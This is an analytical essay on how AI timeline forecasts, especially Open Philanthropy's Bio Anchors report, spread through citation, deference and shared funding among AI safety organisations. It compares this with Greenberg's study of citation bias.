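**Citation bias** is the systematic neglect of papers whose content conflicts with a claim. Of the 214 citations to the ten data papers, 94% went to the four supportive papers and 6% to the six critical ones. The laboratory behind the four supportive papers had also written two of the critical ones and never cited one of those two again, so the neglect was not hostility to rival scientists.

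**Amplification** is the growth of a belief without new data, when authors support it by citing papers that contain none. Greenberg measured this by counting citation paths, which are chains of citations from one paper to another. If ten papers cite a review that cites four experiments, they add forty paths to those experiments without adding a new experiment. Between 1996 and 2007, supportive citations increased sevenfold to 636, while supportive paths increased 777-fold to 220,553. The critical view had 28 paths. Four reviews by a single research group lay on 95% of all paths.

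**Invention** covers several ways of creating facts through citation. Authors cited a hypothesis as though it were a finding, cited papers that did not address the point, or presented conference abstracts as full papers. They also changed the meaning of what they cited. For example, three papers cited one study as confirming the claim, although it had found none of the protein in three of five patients and only a few affected fibres in the other two.

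Greenberg then simulated a literature in which authors who cited supportive evidence also cited the critical evidence available at the time. He measured authority much as search engines rank pages. In the simulation, five of the six neglected papers became authorities alongside the supportive ones. Neglect of the critical evidence was therefore enough to explain why only the supportive side had authority. Greenberg did not test the claim itself, so the study could not show that it was false. He suggested that the literature was "possibly an information cascade" and that many authors may not have known about the critical data, which no review article mentioned.

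To see whether the same distortions reached funders, Greenberg requested 27 funded grant proposals from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's medical research agency, under freedom of information law. The NIH released nine, apparently the most relevant. Eight contained citation bias or invention. Of their 23 citations to the data papers, 20 went to the supportive papers, two misrepresented a critical paper as supportive, and only one acknowledged critical content. Some applicants used the distortions to justify their requests. One proposal stated as fact that the protein builds up early in the disease, "justifying our focused investigation", and cited two papers that had presented this only as a hypothesis or as likely.

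This is the closest parallel to the idea that grantees' urgency influences funders, but it covers only the applicants' side. All nine proposals had won funding, so Greenberg could not compare them with rejected ones to test whether the distortions helped. He also did not have the reviewers' reasons for approving them. The NIH had not originated the claim in the proposals, whereas a foundation that publishes its own AI timeline may find its own forecast in an application.

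### What a similar study of AI timelines would need

A study like Greenberg's needs a specific claim, such as "transformative AI is more likely than not to arrive by 2040". Researchers would have to collect every statement about it that a defined group of organisations made over several years, including those in strategy pages, fundraising appeals, papers, forum posts and podcast transcripts. For comparison, the group should include organisations that the funder has never supported.

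For each statement, two people who don't know who funds whom would separately record the date, the probability, the definition of AI, the sources cited, and whether the author added any analysis. They would then trace the forecasts back to their data and assumptions, since two reports with different authors may use the same estimate of how much computing power transformative AI requires. Matching the statements to dated records of grants and jobs would show whether an organisation began citing a forecast before or after it first received money from the forecaster's employer.

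Greenberg's categories carry over, with some difficulties:

| Distortion | What it would look like in AI timelines | Why it is harder to establish |
|---|---|---|
| Citation bias | Authors cite forecasts with early dates and ignore equally careful ones with later dates. | No experiment contradicts an early date, so researchers must judge which forecasts deserved a citation. |
| Amplification | Strategy pages and appeals cite one another, and the chains end at one or two original analyses. | Many forecasts combine new work with borrowed estimates, so originality is a matter of degree. |
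| Hypothesis cited as fact | A 50% chance by 2040 becomes "AI will arrive by 2040". | Speakers often leave out the uncertainty to save time. |
| Citation to an irrelevant source | The cited page gives no date, or gives one for a different level of AI. | Authors edit web pages, so researchers need archived copies. |

The biggest difference is the lack of contrary data on AI timelines, since Greenberg could compare the literature with counts of muscle fibres. An imbalance in citations would also be weaker evidence of bias here. Greenberg observed that authors have little reason to keep writing about a negative result, and the same is probably true of a distant date. An organisation that expects AI in 2080 has no urgent appeal to publish, so early dates could dominate the documents even if nobody ignored the later ones. To allow for this, researchers could compare how often funded and unfunded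 authors cite the same late forecasts when they discuss timelines.

Grant applications would be the hardest documents to get. Greenberg obtained a government agency's files under freedom of information law, which generally does not cover private foundations. A funder would have to voluntarily release applications, including rejected ones, and the internal notes in which its staff explained any change in their timelines. If those notes cited grantees' warnings, researchers could check whether the warnings could be traced to the funder's own forecast. They would still need interviews to find the dates that people adopted without citing anyone.

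## Open Philanthropy's Bio Anchors forecast and the dispute over its influence

In the 2020 report "Bio Anchors", Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy put the median date for transformative AI at 2050. According to *Grokking Bioanchors*, Epoch AI's guide to the report, Bio Anchors has probably had a major influence on many AI safety researchers, although few people have read it in full. The main dispute about Bio Anchors is whether it led people to expect AI too late.

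### From a brain to a date

Cotra asked when a developer will be able to afford enough computation to train a transformative AI system. She defined a transformative system as software that would make the world economy grow about ten times as fast, at 20% to 30% a year, if people used it wherever it was profitable. Researchers measure computation in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations, and training GPT-3, the most advanced AI system of 2020, took about 10²³ FLOP.

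Nobody knew how much computation such a system would need, so Cotra started from the human brain. Joe Carlsmith, a colleague at Open Philanthropy, had estimated that a brain does the equivalent of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP a second. At a middle value of 10¹⁵, a brain uses 10²⁴ FLOP over the 10⁹ seconds (about 32 years) a person takes to mature, which gives one possible answer, or "anchor". But a child starts with a brain that evolution has already shaped. Counting evolution as well gives 10⁴¹ FLOP, assuming about 10²⁰ animals alive at a time, each averaging 10⁵ FLOP a second, for 10¹⁶ seconds.

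Three anchors between these extremes assume a neural network about as powerful as a brain, trained with 2020 methods. The computation needed to train it depends on its "horizon", roughly how long it takes to learn whether a change has made the system better. The blogger Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* (2022), compares playing a slot machine, where feedback takes a second, with starting a company, where it might take ten years. The remaining anchor assumes a network with as many adjustable numbers as the human genome has bytes, because evolution found the brain by searching through genomes.

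Cotra adjusted the raw figures in light of existing AI. For example, she raised the figure for a human lifetime from 10²⁴ to 10²⁸ FLOP, partly because engineers' designs are often less efficient than nature's.

| Anchor | What it assumes | Median requirement in 2020 (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Training takes as much computation as a person growing up | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Short horizon | Brain-sized network, feedback within about 17 minutes | 10³¹ | 20% |
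| Genome | Network with as many parameters as the genome has bytes | 3 × 10³³ | 10% |
| Medium horizon | Brain-sized network, feedback within about 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Long horizon | Brain-sized network, feedback within about 32 years | 10³⁸ | 15% |
| Evolution | Training takes as much computation as all animal brains in history | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

The other 10% of the weight covers the possibility that all six anchors are too low. The medians come from a commenter on *Contradict my take on OpenPhil’s past AI beliefs* who quotes Cotra, and the weights come from Alexander. Epoch AI's guide swaps the weights of the short and long horizons, and some of its medians differ from these by a factor of ten.

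Cotra expected better algorithms to halve each requirement every 2 to 3.5 years, depending on the anchor, until it had fallen by a factor of between 100 and 100,000. Developers would also be able to afford more computation. A dollar bought about 10¹⁷ FLOP in 2020, and Cotra assumed that this amount would double every 2.5 years, up to a millionfold increase. Cotra also assumed that the largest training run would cost $1 billion in 2025, and that spending would then double every two years until it reached 1% of the GDP of the largest economy.

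Each anchor's date is the year when the falling requirement meets the rising budget. Weighting and combining the anchors gave a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and 78% by 2100. Cotra rounded the median to 2050 to avoid suggesting too much precision.

### How much the weights matter

A simplified version with two anchors shows how much the date depends on the weights. Under Cotra's assumptions, a developer in 2035 could spend $32 billion and get 6.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP for each dollar, or about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP in total. By then, better algorithms would have cut the short-horizon requirement from 10³¹ to 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP, which is slightly more than the developer could afford until 2036.

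The long-horizon requirement can't fall below 10³⁴, because Cotra allowed algorithms to cut it by a factor of 10,000 at most. If American GDP grows 3% a year from $21 trillion in 2020, spending reaches its ceiling in the early 2040s. After that, the budget grows only as fast as the economy, so the developer has to wait for computing to get cheaper. The long-horizon system becomes affordable in about 2063.

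Each anchor is a wide range, so suppose the date is equally likely to fall anywhere within 15 years of 2036 if the short horizon is right, and within 15 years of 2063 if the long horizon is right. With 80% of the weight on the short horizon, the combined median is 2040. With equal weights it is about 2050, and with 80% on the long horizon it is 2059. Changing the weights therefore moves the median by almost twenty years, even with no new evidence about brains, chips or budgets.

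Cotra chose the weights by judgment and said any median from about 2040 to about 2090 was plausible. The economist David Roodman reviewed a draft in April 2020. His main criticism, quoted in *Roodman's thoughts on biological anchors* (2022), was of the "ecumenical" way it combined the anchors. Alexander changed the weights and several other assumptions in Cotra's spreadsheet, but the median moved only from 2052 to about 2065 because some changes made the forecast earlier and others made it later.

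### How the date moved

Cotra's *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020) introduced the Bio Anchors report to readers of the forum LessWrong that September. In the post, Cotra asked them not to spread key charts on social media because the conclusions did not yet reflect Open Philanthropy's "institutional view" and might contain errors.

The report's results were close to Cotra's overall view at the time, which gave transformative AI about a 15% chance by 2036. In August 2022, three months before ChatGPT came out, Cotra raised that to 35% in *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*. The new median was 2040, with a 15% chance by 2030 and 60% by 2050. In March 2026, after moving to METR, Cotra wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that forecasts about AI and software engineering made that January already felt "much too conservative". Those forecasts were for 2026, and Cotra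 did not turn them into a new date for transformative AI in the same terms as the 2020 report.

Others got earlier dates from Cotra's model. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, called the report the best thing anyone had written about AI timelines, but thought it greatly overestimated how much computation transformative AI would need. He recalled in 2025 that when he put his own values into the spreadsheet, the median came out at about 2030. A sceptic replied that if the same method can produce 2030 or 2050, people probably start with an intuition and choose the parameters afterwards. Kokotajlo answered that playing with the model had changed his intuitions, though he agreed that people tend to fit models to what they already believe.

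In Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), Alexander blames the late date mostly on one input. Cotra had assumed that better algorithms would make training about 30% more efficient each year, but Epoch AI estimates that efficiency tripled each year. Cotra had relied mainly on a study of image recognition and admitted doing "very little research" on this part of the model. Alexander calculates that Cotra expected the combined growth from algorithms, hardware and spending to be 3.6-fold a year, while the actual figure was 10.7-fold. A ten-billionfold increase takes 18 years at the slower rate and less than ten at the faster one. Putting the updated figures into a later Open Philanthropy model built on Cotra's gives a date of about 2030.

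This explanation suggests an honest mistake about a number that Cotra had flagged as weak. Social pressure isn't needed to explain the mistake, but it could have contributed, since a forecaster choosing between uncertain values may lean towards the one that sounds more respectable.

### Karnofsky's forecast and its sources

In 2021 Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, published his own timeline on his blog, Cold Takes. He put the chance of transformative AI at more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two-thirds by 2100. He meant AI that could automate essentially all the human work that speeds up science and technology. This standard does not include economic growth and may be easier to meet than Cotra's.

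In Cold Takes' *Forecasting transformative AI* (2021), Karnofsky called Bio Anchors the forecast he found "most informative". In Cold Takes' *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, he agreed with most of the specific criticisms he had heard. He defended the method as a way to set limits on the plausible dates, and did not treat its median as a precise prediction.

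Cold Takes' *Where AI forecasting stands today* (2021) contains a table of the evidence behind his forecast. Three of the items in it came with probabilities that readers could compare:

| Source | By 2036 | By about 2060 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey of AI researchers | 20% | 50% | 70% |
| Bio Anchors | more than 10% | 50% (by 2055) | 80% |
| Report by Tom Davidson of Open Philanthropy | 8% | 13% | 20% |

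Davidson's report estimated the chance of such AI from little more than how long people had been trying to build it and how much they had invested in it. An unweighted average of the three sources would be a little under 40% by 2060 and 57% by 2100. Karnofsky's figures are higher, so he presumably gave Davidson's forecast of a late arrival less than a third of the weight.

In 2022, outside reviewers chose Karnofsky's post for a "red team" exercise, in which people look for weaknesses in an argument. They found that he had reported his sources accurately and that his forecast was broadly consistent with them. They also noted that six of the nine pieces in his table were Open Philanthropy analyses, which Karnofsky had partly disclosed, and asked him to state how much weight each source had.

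Those six analyses were not independent, since colleagues share advisers and assumptions, but they were not copies of each other either. Cotra and Davidson used different methods and arrived at dates that were far apart. Karnofsky's use of the analyses shows a funder relying heavily on its own research. It doesn't show grantees repeating the funder's forecast back to it, which the loop requires. The reviewers thought the post was more likely to lengthen its readers' timelines than to shorten them.

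### The argument over who controlled what

Eliezer Yudkowsky criticized the Bio Anchors method in 2021. He argued that the amount of computation the brain does is a poor guide to how much a machine of a different design would need, and that researchers would probably find a new approach to AI well before 2050. In 2026, Alexander concluded that researchers had not yet broken with existing methods in this way, but that Yudkowsky had been right to expect an earlier date.

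In his December 2025 post about Open Philanthropy, Yudkowsky wrote that its staff had told him in person that Cotra's report represented the organisation's view. He recalled that they had also told him such views would determine whether it funded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which he co-founded. He accused Open Philanthropy of promoting its forecasts, including its low estimates of the risk that AI would destroy humanity, at the expense of "saner beliefs".

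Yudkowsky also said he would change his mind if he saw evidence that, before ChatGPT, people with median timelines shorter than 30 years had controlled substantial funding, or that Open Philanthropy had put its reputation behind their views. He would not count internal debate or forum posts by mid-level staff. He was also unimpressed by an official concession that AI had a 10% chance of arriving by 2036. He compared it to a well-dressed expert on a sinking ship announcing a 10% chance of sinking within the week, just as a few passengers begin to listen to someone shouting for everyone to get to the lifeboats.

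Several of Yudkowsky's critics largely agreed with him about what Open Philanthropy had believed. The former grantee from the Center for Human-Compatible AI accepted that "~30 year median timelines" was a fair summary of its view in about 2020. The mathematician Owen Cotton-Barratt, responding to the EA Forum copy of *Contradict my take on OpenPhil’s past AI beliefs*, thought Yudkowsky overstated the case but was right about the direction.

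That belief may not have determined which grants were made. Karnofsky replied that a 10% to 50% chance of AGI by 2036 had "felt like plenty to motivate urgent action". Between 2016 and 2022, when he oversaw Open Philanthropy's work on AI risk, he had spent much of his time asking what the funder should do if AGI were ten, five or three years away. He now puts the chance above 50% by about 2031, and he accepted that his earlier timelines might have been bad, depending on how foreseeable the change was. But he did not think better forecasts would have led to better grants. The people with the shortest timelines had mostly wanted more money for technical research and less work on policy, and he still thinks that would have been a mistake.

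Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, had the impression that most of Open Philanthropy's AI safety funding was aimed at scenarios with shorter timelines and higher risk than the views Yudkowsky attributed to it. Many staff believed they could do more good in those scenarios. Shlegeris argued that they would have made very different grants if they had simply planned for AI to arrive in more than 30 years. As evidence, he cited Karnofsky's 2016 statement that the 10% chance within 20 years was important to the priority he gave AI.

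Karnofsky was defending his own decisions, and Shlegeris gave an impression rather than a count of grants. Yudkowsky also has a stake, since MIRI wanted the money. But the 2016 statement supports the defence, and it was made nine years before the dispute. Yudkowsky replied that if funders tell researchers that AI is probably many years off but that they would like some papers just in case, they will get papers that make things worse.

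The size of MIRI's grant may have had little to do with AI timelines. One participant recalled a grant write-up in which Open Philanthropy said it could have given MIRI anything from $500,000 to $1.5 million and had chosen the lowest figure because of the signal it would send. The same participant had heard that academics dismissed MIRI as cranks and that Open Philanthropy feared for its own credibility. If so, Open Philanthropy gave MIRI less because of MIRI's reputation, and might not have given more even if it had held shorter timelines.

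The charge of promotion depends on whether publishing a report counts as promoting its conclusions. Cotton-Barratt saw the reports as earnest attempts to work things out in public, and considered any distortion from the funder's involvement minor compared with the benefit of having the discussion at all. Yudkowsky agreed that the staff were earnest but thought they had failed to see how hard it is to keep beliefs about timelines free of "what plays well with our funders and friends".

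Open Philanthropy's staff did produce work that pointed to earlier dates, though most of it narrowly misses Yudkowsky's deadline or his criteria. Cotra's median of 2040 appeared before ChatGPT, but in a forum post. In January 2023 Davidson published a model that added the effect of AI speeding up AI research and brought the median forward to 2043. That was two months after ChatGPT, but an engineer on the project recalled that the basic model existed by December 2021 and that the report was nearly final before ChatGPT's release. The former grantee thought two months was far too short for a large organisation to notice a change in opinion and reverse its publishing strategy, as the funder would have had to do if it had been holding the report back.

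The former grantee attributed the deference to Open Philanthropy more to its reputation than to its money, and compared it to the deference Yudkowsky receives from his own followers. A funder's reputation also affects people who will never apply to it for a grant, so a study of grantees alone would miss much of its influence.

### Influence towards later dates

Yudkowsky had included "Oxford EAs", the effective altruists around Oxford University, in his complaint. Toby Ord, one of the best known of them, replied with data from 2017, when he had asked staff at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute to draw their probability curves for AGI without seeing one another's. Their eight medians were 2024, 2032, 2034, 2034, 2034, 2035, 2054 and 2079, with a group median of 2034. William MacAskill, another Oxford philosopher, remembered that people close to Open Philanthropy also tended to expect AI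 sooner than the forecast in Cotra's report.

| Date of forecast | Forecaster | Median |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Eight Future of Humanity Institute staff | 2034 |
| 2020 | Cotra | 2050 |
| Soon after | Kokotajlo, using Cotra's model | about 2030 |
| 2021 | Karnofsky | about 2060 |
| August 2022 | Cotra | 2040 |
| January 2023 | Davidson's model | 2043 |
| December 2025 | Karnofsky | about 2031 |

Some forecasts were for AGI and others for transformative AI, so some of the gap between them comes from the definitions. Matthew Barnett, who commented on Yudkowsky's post, still considered a median of about 2050 reasonable for Cotra's demanding definition. Even so, safety researchers who adopted the funder's median in 2020 would mostly have had to move their dates later. Their urgency can't have come from that median, which is strong evidence against a simple loop in which the funder publishes a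 near date and grantees repeat it.

Open Philanthropy also did not seem to give much weight to safety researchers' shorter timelines. In a forum discussion of Davidson's model, one participant had the impression that Open Philanthropy's timelines were two to three times as long as the median safety researcher's. The participant suspected that funders dismissed the difference because people who expect AI soon are more likely to choose safety work. A funder that reasons this way is correcting for selection, perhaps too much. Its b in the feedback equation is close to zero, so its timelines and the researchers' do not reinforce each other.

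None of this rules out influence by the funder. If Yudkowsky is right, some researchers presented their work in terms of a distant date because they wanted grants, which made the funder's forecast look more widely shared than it was. More people may also have adopted Cotra's model than accepted her date. Kokotajlo rejected the 2050 median but used the same framework to reach 2030, so both forecasts assume that computation is the main thing to measure.

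Shlegeris's defence of the funder also suggests how its choice of projects could have started a feedback loop even if its median forecast was late. If Open Philanthropy's median was 2050 but it preferred projects that would be useful if AI came by 2035, it would have supported many people who expected AI by then. Its staff might later have taken those grantees' worry as a reason to move the funder's own forecast earlier.

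Karnofsky's median moved by almost thirty years between 2021 and 2025, to roughly where Kokotajlo's had been. The funder could have slowly given in to the people around it, but it could also have been responding to ChatGPT and its successors. Karnofsky did not explain in his reply what had changed his mind.

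## Who cites which forecasts, and who paid for them

Karnofsky listed the sources behind his 2021 forecast, but most people who quote an AI timeline don't list theirs. Clarke worried about what would follow if nearly all their dates came from the same ten or so people. Someone who keeps hearing one date may become too sure of it and hold on to it too long. Groups that talk mainly among themselves may settle on a date for no good reason. And people who never say whom they trust never have to ask whether they chose well. Clarke suggested that people name their source when they give a date, even if the source is just someone who seems to have thought hard about the question.

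One reader replied with an example from 2018. More than a dozen people had told the reader that AI was about to reach a certain capability, citing smart people they trusted. When the reader pressed a couple of them, the claim traced back to Demis Hassabis, who runs the AI company DeepMind, so the dozen opinions were little more evidence than one. But Hassabis was right, and AI reached that capability about a year later.

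### Whom forum users say they trust

Clarke ran a survey to find out who the ten people might be. In October 2022, 91 users of the EA Forum and LessWrong ranked the three people they deferred to most on AI timelines. Two answers, Cotra and the respondent's own judgment, each came up at least twice as often as any other. Kokotajlo, Karnofsky, Yudkowsky and the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano came next, each with roughly twice as many mentions as anyone below them. Giving first choices more points than second and third choices made little difference to the results.

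Clarke and a colleague also grouped people whose views depend on similar assumptions or arguments. They labelled one group "Open Philanthropy" for convenience. It contained Cotra, Karnofsky, Christiano and Bio Anchors. So three of the five people respondents named most often were in the same group, and a respondent who trusted all three was relying on fewer than three independent opinions.

This supports Clarke's worry that a few people have a lot of influence. It gives less support to the suspicion that hardly anyone thinks for themselves, since respondents' own judgment was one of the two most common answers. However, people like to believe they have worked things out on their own, and one reader suggested that the survey really shows whom people *claim* to defer to. Some respondents who named a less famous person may also have been deferring to Cotra indirectly.

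Anyone who saw the survey advertised could answer it, so the 91 respondents may not be typical even of forum users. The survey recorded the order of people's choices but not how much weight each one had. It also didn't specify how much someone had to study another person's forecast before counting the resulting opinion as their own, so a respondent who spent half an hour putting numbers into Cotra's spreadsheet could have answered either "Cotra" or "myself".

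In late 2022, deferring to Cotra meant accepting a median of about 2040, which was later than many safety researchers expected. An informal LessWrong poll also suggests that deference made people's timelines longer. Readers gave notably earlier dates for their own view than for their view after considering other people's opinions. The person who ran the poll called this weak evidence, and added that people with medians under 15 years often kept them private, partly because such short timelines seemed strange to outsiders.

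One reply to Clarke described "anti-deference", in which AI safety supporters distrust a sceptic, such as the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, so much that his doubts make them expect AGI sooner. A survey of only whom people trust would not measure this.

Another reply proposed an experiment that would measure deference directly. Researchers would ask people for a probability, show them someone else's, and ask again. Under a simple model in which the two people have separate evidence, the new odds should be the product of their earlier odds. Someone at 25% (odds of 1 to 3) who hears 75% (3 to 1) should move to 50%. By showing grantees their funder's forecast, researchers could estimate *a* in the feedback equation, the share of the funder's shift that grantees adopt.

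### Who pays for the forecasts

Open Philanthropy wrote Bio Anchors itself, and it has also given money to several organisations whose forecasts or data other people cite.

Coefficient Giving has the strongest financial tie to Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists $47.8 million from Coefficient Giving between June 2022 and October 2026, about 96% of the total for donations with a stated amount. The list omits small gifts and gives no amounts for Epoch AI's paid work for companies and governments. The latest entry, for $22.7 million, is a third of the $68 million renewal that Coefficient Giving announced in 2026, so it is probably the first of three yearly payments. Epoch AI plans to roughly triple its capacity with the renewal. Epoch AI says editorial independence is one of its conditions for working with a partner, but it could not easily replace a donor of this size.

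Metaculus is a website that combines many people's forecasts. Good Ventures' *Metaculus — Platform Development* records a $5.5 million grant in May 2022, meant to give "Open Philanthropy, our grantees, and many others" better tools for planning. That is an ordinary reason to fund forecasting, but it also means the funder hoped its grantees would use forecasts it had paid for, which are the first two links of the loop. Two later grants, *Metaculus — Platform Development (2023)* and *Metaculus — Platform Development (2024)*, added $3 million and $2.75 million. Open Philanthropy's *Metaculus — Forecasting Tournaments* added $532,400 for contests between AI models and human forecasters.

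The Forecasting Research Institute studies how to make forecasts more accurate. In 2022 it ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), in which specialists debated threats to humanity with superforecasters, generalists chosen for their strong records on resolved questions. Schukraft (2023), writing for Open Philanthropy, said that the funder had not paid specifically for the tournament. But Open Philanthropy had paid for planning work by the institute's chief scientist, Philip Tetlock, in October 2021, and two months after the tournament ended it recommended the first of its large grants to the institute, which its *Forecasting Research Institute — Science of Forecasting* puts at $6.3 million. It recommended another $10.08 million in February 2025, and its *Forecasting Research Institute — AI Progress Forecasting Panel* records $1.07 million for a panel of AI experts.

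AI Impacts surveys researchers who publish at leading AI conferences. Good Ventures' *AI Impacts — Expert Survey on Progress in AI* records $345,000 for AI Impacts' 2023 survey, and Open Philanthropy lists at least another $1 million for AI Impacts' general costs.

Two other prominent sources do not list Coefficient Giving as a donor. In September 2025, AI Futures Project (2025) reported $1.44 million from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, another funder of AI safety, and $3.05 million from private donors it did not name. METR names more than a dozen supporters but says it has many others. Its first large donation came through the Audacious Project, a group of donors that includes the Gates Foundation and MacKenzie Scott, according to METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024). That year the group also supported projects on school meals and the Great Barrier Reef, so these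 donors probably did not choose METR because of its staff's AI timelines.

METR has personal ties to Coefficient Giving. Cotra works at METR, and Karnofsky is a former unpaid adviser to it, according to METR's *Holden Karnofsky*. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* reports that METR has hired former employees of Coefficient Giving, Longview Philanthropy and 80,000 Hours. METR began as a project of Christiano's Alignment Research Center, and Christiano is married to a senior AI adviser at Coefficient Giving. The AI Futures Project's tie is more distant. Eli Lifland, one of its researchers, co-founded Sage, a forecasting software developer that received $550,000 from Open Philanthropy, according to the funder's *Sage — Software Tools for Forecasting*.

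Coefficient Giving acknowledges ties like these in its *Conflict of Interest Policy*, which says that many staff are involved in, or personally close to, organisations and communities that benefit from its grants. Coefficient Giving considers the connections useful for gathering information as well as a source of conflicts.

| Source | Producer | Known funders and amounts | Examples of people who use it |
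|---|---|---|---|
| Bio Anchors | Open Philanthropy staff | Open Philanthropy, in-house | Karnofsky, Kokotajlo |
| Data on computing power and AI capabilities | Epoch AI | Coefficient Giving, $47.8 million by October 2026, with most of a $68 million renewal still to come; other donors, about $2.2 million | Alexander |
| XPT and expert panel | Forecasting Research Institute | Open Philanthropy, at least $17.5 million, none of it specifically for the XPT | 80,000 Hours |
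| AGI questions on Metaculus | Metaculus users | Good Ventures, on Open Philanthropy's advice, and Open Philanthropy, about $11.8 million since 2022 | 80,000 Hours, PauseAI |
| Survey of AI researchers | AI Impacts | Open Philanthropy, $345,000 for the 2023 survey and at least $1 million in general support | 80,000 Hours |
| *AI 2027* | AI Futures Project | Survival and Flourishing Fund, $1.44 million; private donors, $3.05 million | 80,000 Hours |
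| Measurements of the length of tasks AI can do | METR | Audacious Project, Longview Philanthropy, Survival and Flourishing Fund and others, amounts not listed | AI Futures Project |

Five of these seven sources come from Coefficient Giving or from people or organizations it has helped to fund. It therefore pays for a large part of the evidence that people cite about AI timelines, but this count does not show what that evidence would have looked like without its money.

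### The forecasts behind one article

80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a 2025 review of expert opinion, offers a way to see how these ties accumulate in practice. 80,000 Hours depends heavily on the same funder. 80,000 Hours' *Our donors* reports that it had received about £45 million by January 2026, more than £20 million of it from Coefficient Giving. The review compares five groups of experts, whose forecasts use different definitions of AGI:

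| Group | Tie to Coefficient Giving | When the group gives AGI a 25% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders of AI companies | Personal: Karnofsky is married to the president of Anthropic | By 2026 |
| Published AI researchers | It paid for the survey | By about 2032 |
| Metaculus users | It funded the platform before this forecast | By 2027 |
| Superforecasters in the XPT | It funds the organisers but did not pay specifically for the tournament | By 2047 |
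| Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with strong records | Indirect: Lifland, a member, co-founded Sage | By about 2029 |

The number of forecasting groups that share a funder with 80,000 Hours depends on what counts as sharing. Coefficient Giving had paid for the survey or platform behind two of the five forecasts. Including organisations that it funded later raises the count to three, including Samotsvety because of Lifland's other project raises it to four, and including Karnofsky because of his marriage raises it to five. Three is the fairest count of groups that share a funder, but two is a better count for judging whether the funder could have influenced the forecasts through its grants.

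The forecasts from funded groups are not consistently earlier, because the order depends on how we classify the superforecasters. The three organisations that share the funder have an average date of 2035, while the other two groups average 2027 or 2028. If we count the superforecasters as unfunded because no grant paid for their tournament, the order reverses, with an average of 2029 or 2030 for funded forecasts and 2034 for the rest.

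Bio Anchors is not among the five groups, so this is not a case of a grantee repeating its funder's forecast. The review also warns that none of the forecasts seems especially reliable, and its author prefers a separate argument from trends in AI. The author does mention the AI 2027 project's forecast. Lifland contributed to that forecast and to another in the review, an overlap that the table of funders could not show.

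80,000 Hours draws a modest conclusion from the five groups, that experts consider AGI before 2030 a realistic possibility. It compares this to 30% of experts saying your plane will explode and 70% saying it won't, where the danger is worth taking seriously even though most experts disagree. That is sensible, but the strength of the warning depends on where the 30% got it. If they all heard it from one mechanic, you have only one mechanic's opinion. Getting off the plane may still be reasonable, but that depends on how good the mechanic is, rather than on how many experts repeated the warning.

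How much weight an author gives each source may matter more than which sources the author cites. In the discussion of *The case for AGI by 2030*, someone who appears to be the article's author gives the superforecasters little weight, on the grounds that they made their forecasts before ChatGPT's release, badly misjudged the growth of computing power, did not seem to know much about AI, and had earned their reputations on short-term political questions. The first two are good reasons to discount an old forecast. The last applies to the other forecasters too, as 80,000 Hours acknowledges. A reader who sees a forecast of later AGI among the sources may therefore not know how little it affected the author's view.

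### Why shared money need not mean shared errors

A common funder does not necessarily give forecasts correlated errors, just as one foundation paying for two thermometers does not make them wrong in the same way.

The 2023 survey of AI researchers shows how little control a funder may have over a result. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) invited everyone they could reach who had published at six leading AI venues in 2022. They kept the invitation vague to avoid attracting people with particular views, and registered their analysis in advance. Of those contacted, 2,778 (15%) responded. Open Philanthropy's grant made the survey possible, but it is hard to see how it could have changed what thousands of researchers at different institutions believed.

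The funder's circle could more easily have influenced the questions. Grace and colleagues thank Cotra, Kokotajlo and many others for their help. The wording matters a great deal, because respondents expected machines to outperform people at every *task* 69 years before all *occupations* could be automated. But most of the questions repeated those in the 2016 and 2022 surveys, which limited anyone's chance to slant them in 2023. Readers have more freedom to slant the results, because they can quote whichever of the two dates suits their argument.

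Money can also create dependence less directly. A funder decides which organisations have enough staff to publish regularly, and a forecaster who never gets a grant may never appear in a review like 80,000 Hours'. A funder that wanted agreement could refuse to fund its critics, but Open Philanthropy has sometimes funded them. Its 2023 contest for arguments that might change its views on AI timelines and risk drew 135 entries. When Schukraft announced the winners, he also announced a separate $75,000 prize for the Forecasting Research Institute's report on the XPT, because the report challenged the worldview behind the funder's AI grants. The superforecasters in that tournament expected AGI much later than most people in AI safety did.

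A funder can also help to choose the experts. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people who were worried that AI would cause an existential catastrophe and 11 who were sceptical, to find out why they disagreed. Open Philanthropy paid for the project, and its staff and the wider effective altruism community recommended the specialists who made up the worried group. This was reasonable for a study of disagreement, which needs people who hold each view. But citing the worried group as independent support for Open Philanthropy's opinions would be double counting.

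Forecasts with different funders can also rely heavily on the same data. According to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the original AI Futures Model predicted when an AI company would sooner fire its human software engineers than give up AI for coding, based on METR's measurements of the length of coding tasks AI can do. METR's *Why donate?* calls the measurements "central to forecasts of when AI will have transformative impacts". If they exaggerate AI's usefulness in ordinary work, every forecast that extrapolates from them will tend to be too early, whoever paid for it. Forecasters now rely on METR's measurements somewhat as they relied on Bio Anchors in 2020, but METR is not among the organisations that Coefficient Giving is known to fund.

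Forecasters also predict progress on METR's benchmark. For *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel to predict both progress on the benchmark and the arrival of AGI. Panel members can predict a measurement without relying on it, but those who have just thought about METR's chart may have it in mind when they consider the date of AGI.

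The XPT and Metaculus forecasts in the 80,000 Hours review are dependent in another way, because they use the same definition of AGI. 80,000 Hours complains that this definition requires robotic skills, which could make the date too late, but not long projects or original scientific insight, which could make it too early. If readers care about AI that can do most office work, both forecasts will mislead them in the same way.

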